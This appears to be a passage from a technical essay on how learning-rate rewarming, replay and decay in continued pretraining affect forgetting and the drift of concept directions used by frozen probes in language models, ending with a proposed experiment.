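rise ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where Δ is the change in all the weights and κ is the curvature of the loss along that change. A model can move a long way where the loss is flat and forget almost nothing. Its concept directions could still rotate during such a move, and the loss on old text would give no sign of it.

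Rewarming also strengthens weight decay. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a common setting, a weight that received no gradient updates would keep about 11% of its value in the rewarmed run and 67% in the run without rewarming.

### Loss rises even on the original text

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, started with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They continued training it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, without replaying Pile data. They tried peak learning rates of 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁴, and found that higher rates led to a lower final loss on SlimPajama but a higher final loss on the Pile. The length of the warmup hardly mattered.

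Rewarming was slow to help. A run at a constant learning rate had the lowest SlimPajama loss for the first 100 billion tokens, and even a model trained from scratch overtook it only after 200 billion. Meditron trained on only about 47 billion tokens, so its high learning rate may not have been the best choice even for learning medicine, though medical papers differ more from Llama 2's data than SlimPajama does from the Pile.

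Rewarming the learning rate can cause forgetting even when the dataset stays the same. Gupta and colleagues rewarmed Pythia's learning rate and trained the model on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile, and its loss on the Pile rose. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated this control with their own 405-million-parameter model. The table gives the largest rise in Pile loss during each run.

| Peak rate | Continuing on the Pile | Switching to SlimPajama |
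|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Doubling the peak rate added 0.10 in both columns, and switching the text added 0.25 at both rates. On these figures the two effects add up, with the rate accounting for 29% of the rise at the lower peak and 44% at the higher. Each figure comes from a single run. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the optimiser's stored averages before continuing, but that alone can't explain the rise, because the loss didn't go up in the run that kept its rate constant.

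Much of the rise on the same text looks like the earlier learning-rate decay in reverse. Tissue and colleagues model the loss during training as

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

where S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far and S₂ measures how far the rate has fallen, with a delay. L₀, A, α and C are constants fitted to the data. In their main fit, C is 0.411, and a fall in the rate eventually adds 1,000 times its size to S₂. Going back up from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ therefore lowers S₂ by 0.27 and raises the loss by about 0.11. Going up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ raises it by about 0.23. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 0.10 and 0.20, on a different model and different text.

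If that explanation is right, the extra loss should disappear when the rate decays again. Gupta and colleagues write that their models did not appear to recover, and Ibrahim and colleagues write that theirs failed to recover quickly. But the runs on the Pile cover only the first 50 and 100 billion tokens. On the schedules they describe, the rate by then was still at about 92% and 78% of its peak, respectively, so neither result shows the effect of a full decay. In the SlimPajama run, which did finish, the Pile loss peaked 0.35 above its starting value and ended 0.27 above it.

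### Replay and schedules that avoid rewarming

Replay reduced forgetting far more than the final decay did. To add replay, Ibrahim and colleagues replaced part of the new text with text from the Pile, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. All these runs rewarmed the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The base model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Replay | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Pile loss after German | German loss |
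|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Even 1% replay removed two-thirds of the rise after SlimPajama and about half of the much larger rise after German, while barely increasing German loss. At 10 billion parameters, 5% replay cut the rise after SlimPajama from 0.23 to 0.04.

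Developers can also avoid rewarming by using what Ibrahim and colleagues call an infinite schedule, in which the learning rate warms up once, falls to a moderate value and stays there through every later dataset. To release a model, they make a copy and decay the rate only for that copy. In a test on three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama, the infinite schedule matched repeated cosine schedules with negligible forgetting, but the test did not include a change in the kind of text.

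DeepSeek took a related approach with its 6-trillion-token code model, starting from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed and using a training mix with 30% of the original kind of data. A probe fitted on the finished general model would therefore be applied to a model that branched off from an earlier checkpoint, not one trained further from the finished model. The same may be true of Qwen2.5-Math.

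The choice of learning rate matters even without rewarming. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compares constant rates of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.12 × 10⁻⁴, apparently on image models, and reports markedly less forgetting at the lower one. It measures forgetting by the loss of a linear probe, which is more relevant to concept directions than prediction loss is. But the probes were probably refitted rather than frozen.

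### Does the rate matter, or only the total amount of training?

A high rate might cause more forgetting simply because it gets more training done in the same number of steps. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted loss curves from models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They express the effect of switching to new text as

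shift = B (1 − (1 + E · S)^(−β))

where S is the sum of the learning rates since the switch, and B, E and β are constants. The shift grows with S but levels off. If β were ½ and E · S were 1 for the run at a constant 3 × 10⁻⁵, then multiplying S by 5.5 would only double the shift (these two values are invented). The formula also implies that a long run at a low rate shifts the loss as much as a short run at a high rate, provided the sums are equal.

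*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tests the alternative by training tiny models on English and then on Spanish until they all reach the same Spanish loss. Models trained at lower learning rates forgot less English, even though all the models had learned Spanish equally well. Below a certain rate, lowering it further didn't reduce forgetting and required proportionally more steps. With replay, the models could train at a high rate without the usual forgetting.

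The learning rate may also affect different abilities differently. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 1B at nine rates between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Accuracy on questions about recent events peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and dropped sharply at the highest rate, while scores for general ability were still rising at that rate. Truth and sentiment directions might likewise drift by different amounts at the same rate, so testing one doesn't show how much the other drifts.

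### Higher rates rotated the residual stream in instruction tuning

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked inside the models. They instruction-tuned four base models of about a billion parameters at a range of constant rates. For each model, they found the k directions along which its residual-stream activations varied most, and compared them with the base model's k directions:

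mean angle = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(Q Q′ᵀ)

The rows of Q and Q′ are the two sets of directions, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of their product. At the same training loss, directions in models trained at higher learning rates had rotated further from those in the base model. Doubling the size of a single step roughly doubled the rotation but less than doubled the fall in loss, so reaching a given loss in large steps took more rotation in total. Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training.

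This angle can miss changes that break a probe. In the earlier toy model, training flips the sign of the second coordinate, but the activations still fill the same plane. The mean angle with k = 2 is therefore zero, although the frozen probe gets half the statements wrong. A concept that accounts for little of the variation might also lie outside the k directions.

A second measurement in the same paper is closer to a test with frozen probes. Rofin and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3, which are networks that break an activation into about 16,000 features and read each one along its own fixed direction. When they applied the autoencoders unchanged to the tuned model, the readings also moved further from their original values at higher learning rates, again at equal training loss. The features have no labels such as true and false, so a change in the readings could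 be a harmless shift or a loss of accuracy.

#### Base models that have finished their decay may drift more

Rofin and colleagues also gave different checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B the same 500 steps of instruction tuning. The amount of rotation was steady across checkpoints from the part of pretraining with a constant learning rate, but rose sharply for those from the final decay. Finished base models such as Llama 2 may therefore be unusually easy to disturb.

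The proposed reason is that a low learning rate lets a model settle where the loss is steeply curved. Take a single weight x with loss ½λx². A plain gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is 10,000, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ multiplies x by 0.7, so x shrinks towards the minimum at zero. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ multiplies it by −2, so x swings further out at every step until it leaves the steep region. AdamW rescales its steps, so the learning rate at which this happens differs, but the same mechanism could explain why rewarming raises the loss on familiar text.

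The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without decay, their estimate of steepness did not rise in the run with decay. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of dataset interfered. Watts and colleagues found a clearer result, but only for loss. They trained models of 60 million parameters from scratch with different lengths of decay, then fine-tuned them on code. The models with shorter decays forgot less of their original text for the same amount learned about code.

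### How far decay, replay and a shared start might limit the drift

The main evidence that rewarming worsens drift is the angles reported by Rofin and colleagues and the rise in loss that occurs even without new text. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), a small study of an image model, adds weak support. Higher learning rates generally led to larger internal changes and more forgetting. The ranking of runs by CKA similarity to the original model was almost fixed after the first of six epochs, when the learning rate was near its peak.

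A later decay in the learning rate might undo some of that drift. In Gupta and colleagues' runs on the Pile, the losses on the Pile and SlimPajama rose and fell together linearly. They suggest that the model leaves a minimum during warmup and returns towards the same one as the rate falls. If the weights do return, the concept directions should largely return with them. But the loss can also recover while the weights settle somewhere else. Rotating the whole representation space changes the directions but not the predictions, so a low loss can't show that the old directions are back.

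*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), a biomedical study, found internal changes that learning-rate decay did not remove. The study temporarily changed the training objective of ModernBERT-type models, which encode text rather than generate it, then returned to the usual objective while the learning rate decayed. The difference in CKA from models that had kept the usual objective throughout was stable between 1.5 and 9.5 billion tokens of this final phase. The study changed the objective rather than the peak learning rate, but it shows that a decay phase doesn't automatically erase the effects of earlier training.

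Replay may also preserve loss without keeping directions fixed. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that, under replay, the similarities among a network's old examples largely survived while the individual activation vectors moved. After such a change, a frozen probe could fail even if a refitted one did well. The drop in loss from 3.56 to 2.83 in Ibrahim and colleagues' German runs is therefore good evidence that 1% replay preserves the ability to predict English, but much weaker evidence that it keeps a truth direction in place.

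The shared starting point should help preserve directions at any learning rate, but individual directions can still move, and a higher rate lets them move further. Rewarming probably increases drift while the rate is high, but it is unknown how much of that increase remains in a finished model.

### Why released models cannot settle it

Meditron 7B had fifteen times BioMistral's peak rate, but also ten times as many new tokens, a different base model and a little replay. If its directions had rotated further, any of these differences could be the reason. Code Llama 13B and 34B are more closely matched. They used the same data and number of tokens, and their peak rates differed by a factor of two. But they differ in size, and only the 13B model was trained to fill gaps in documents. Developers also tend to release just one run of each model, after the learning rate has decayed, so these releases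 can't be used to measure how much drift the decay removed or how much the drift would differ with another random seed.

### An experiment that could

A direct test needs a base model with public training data, such as one of the OLMo models, so that a control run can continue on the same text. The researcher would fit truth, sentiment and harmfulness directions on the base, fix the layer and token position, and then vary only two things:

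- the text, either the original mixture or source code, without replay
- the peak learning rate, set to the base run's final rate, half its peak or its full peak

Each run would hold its learning rate constant for 45 billion tokens after a short warmup, then lower it over another 5 billion to the same low value in every run. A cosine schedule would be less suitable because it starts to decay as soon as the warmup ends, leaving no clear point for a measurement before decay. With three seeds, the design takes 18 runs, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours for a one-billion-parameter model on Nvidia H100s at 40% of peak speed.

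Testing this requires several seeds at each learning rate. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained two biomedical models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, and their average CKA was 0.50. A difference between two learning rates is therefore weak evidence that the rate matters unless it exceeds the difference between seeds at the same rate.

Before and after the decay, the researcher would measure the frozen probe's AUC, a refitted probe's AUC, the rotation angle, and the effect of the old steering vector at a strength that disturbs neutral text by a fixed amount. No single measure is enough. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on code lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's score fell to 0.792. The frozen score alone would have overstated the loss of information by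 about a factor of two. The researcher would also need the angle because a small rotation barely lowers AUC.

The possible explanations predict different patterns in the angle.

| Hypothesis | Original text, before decay | Code, before decay | After decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high rate moves directions by itself | Grows with the peak rate | Grows by a similar amount | Differences between rates remain |
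| A high rate disturbs directions only temporarily | Grows with the peak rate | Grows by a similar amount | Differences between rates mostly disappear |
| New text moves directions, whatever the rate | Small at every rate | Large even at the lowest rate | The gap between texts remains |
| A high rate amplifies the effect of new text | Small at every rate | Grows with the peak rate | Differences between rates remain for code |

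The two AUCs and the steering effect would help show whether a direction had rotated, the concept had been lost or only the later layers had changed.

The researcher can separate the last hypothesis from the first by measuring how much the angle increases from the lowest to the highest learning rate on code, then subtracting the same increase on the original text. The same calculation on the peak losses in Ibrahim and colleagues' control gives (0.45 − 0.35) − (0.20 − 0.10) = 0. A value near zero for angles would mean that the learning rate and the new text affect directions independently, as they did the peak losses.

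The run with the higher learning rate learns more from the same number of code tokens, and that alone could explain a larger angle. Saving checkpoints during training would let the researcher compare runs at equal loss on code, as Rofin and colleagues did for instruction tuning. If the angles match at equal loss, the learning rate affects drift only by changing how much the model learns.

A first attempt might need no training, because Ibrahim and colleagues have released checkpoints from throughout continued pretraining for most of their models. If these include the runs at different peak rates, a researcher could fit a sentiment direction on the model trained on the Pile and track it as training switches to SlimPajama or German. The 405-million-parameter models may be too small for a good truth probe, but sentiment was already easy to find in the smallest GPT-2. Another limitation is that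 each setting has only one seed.
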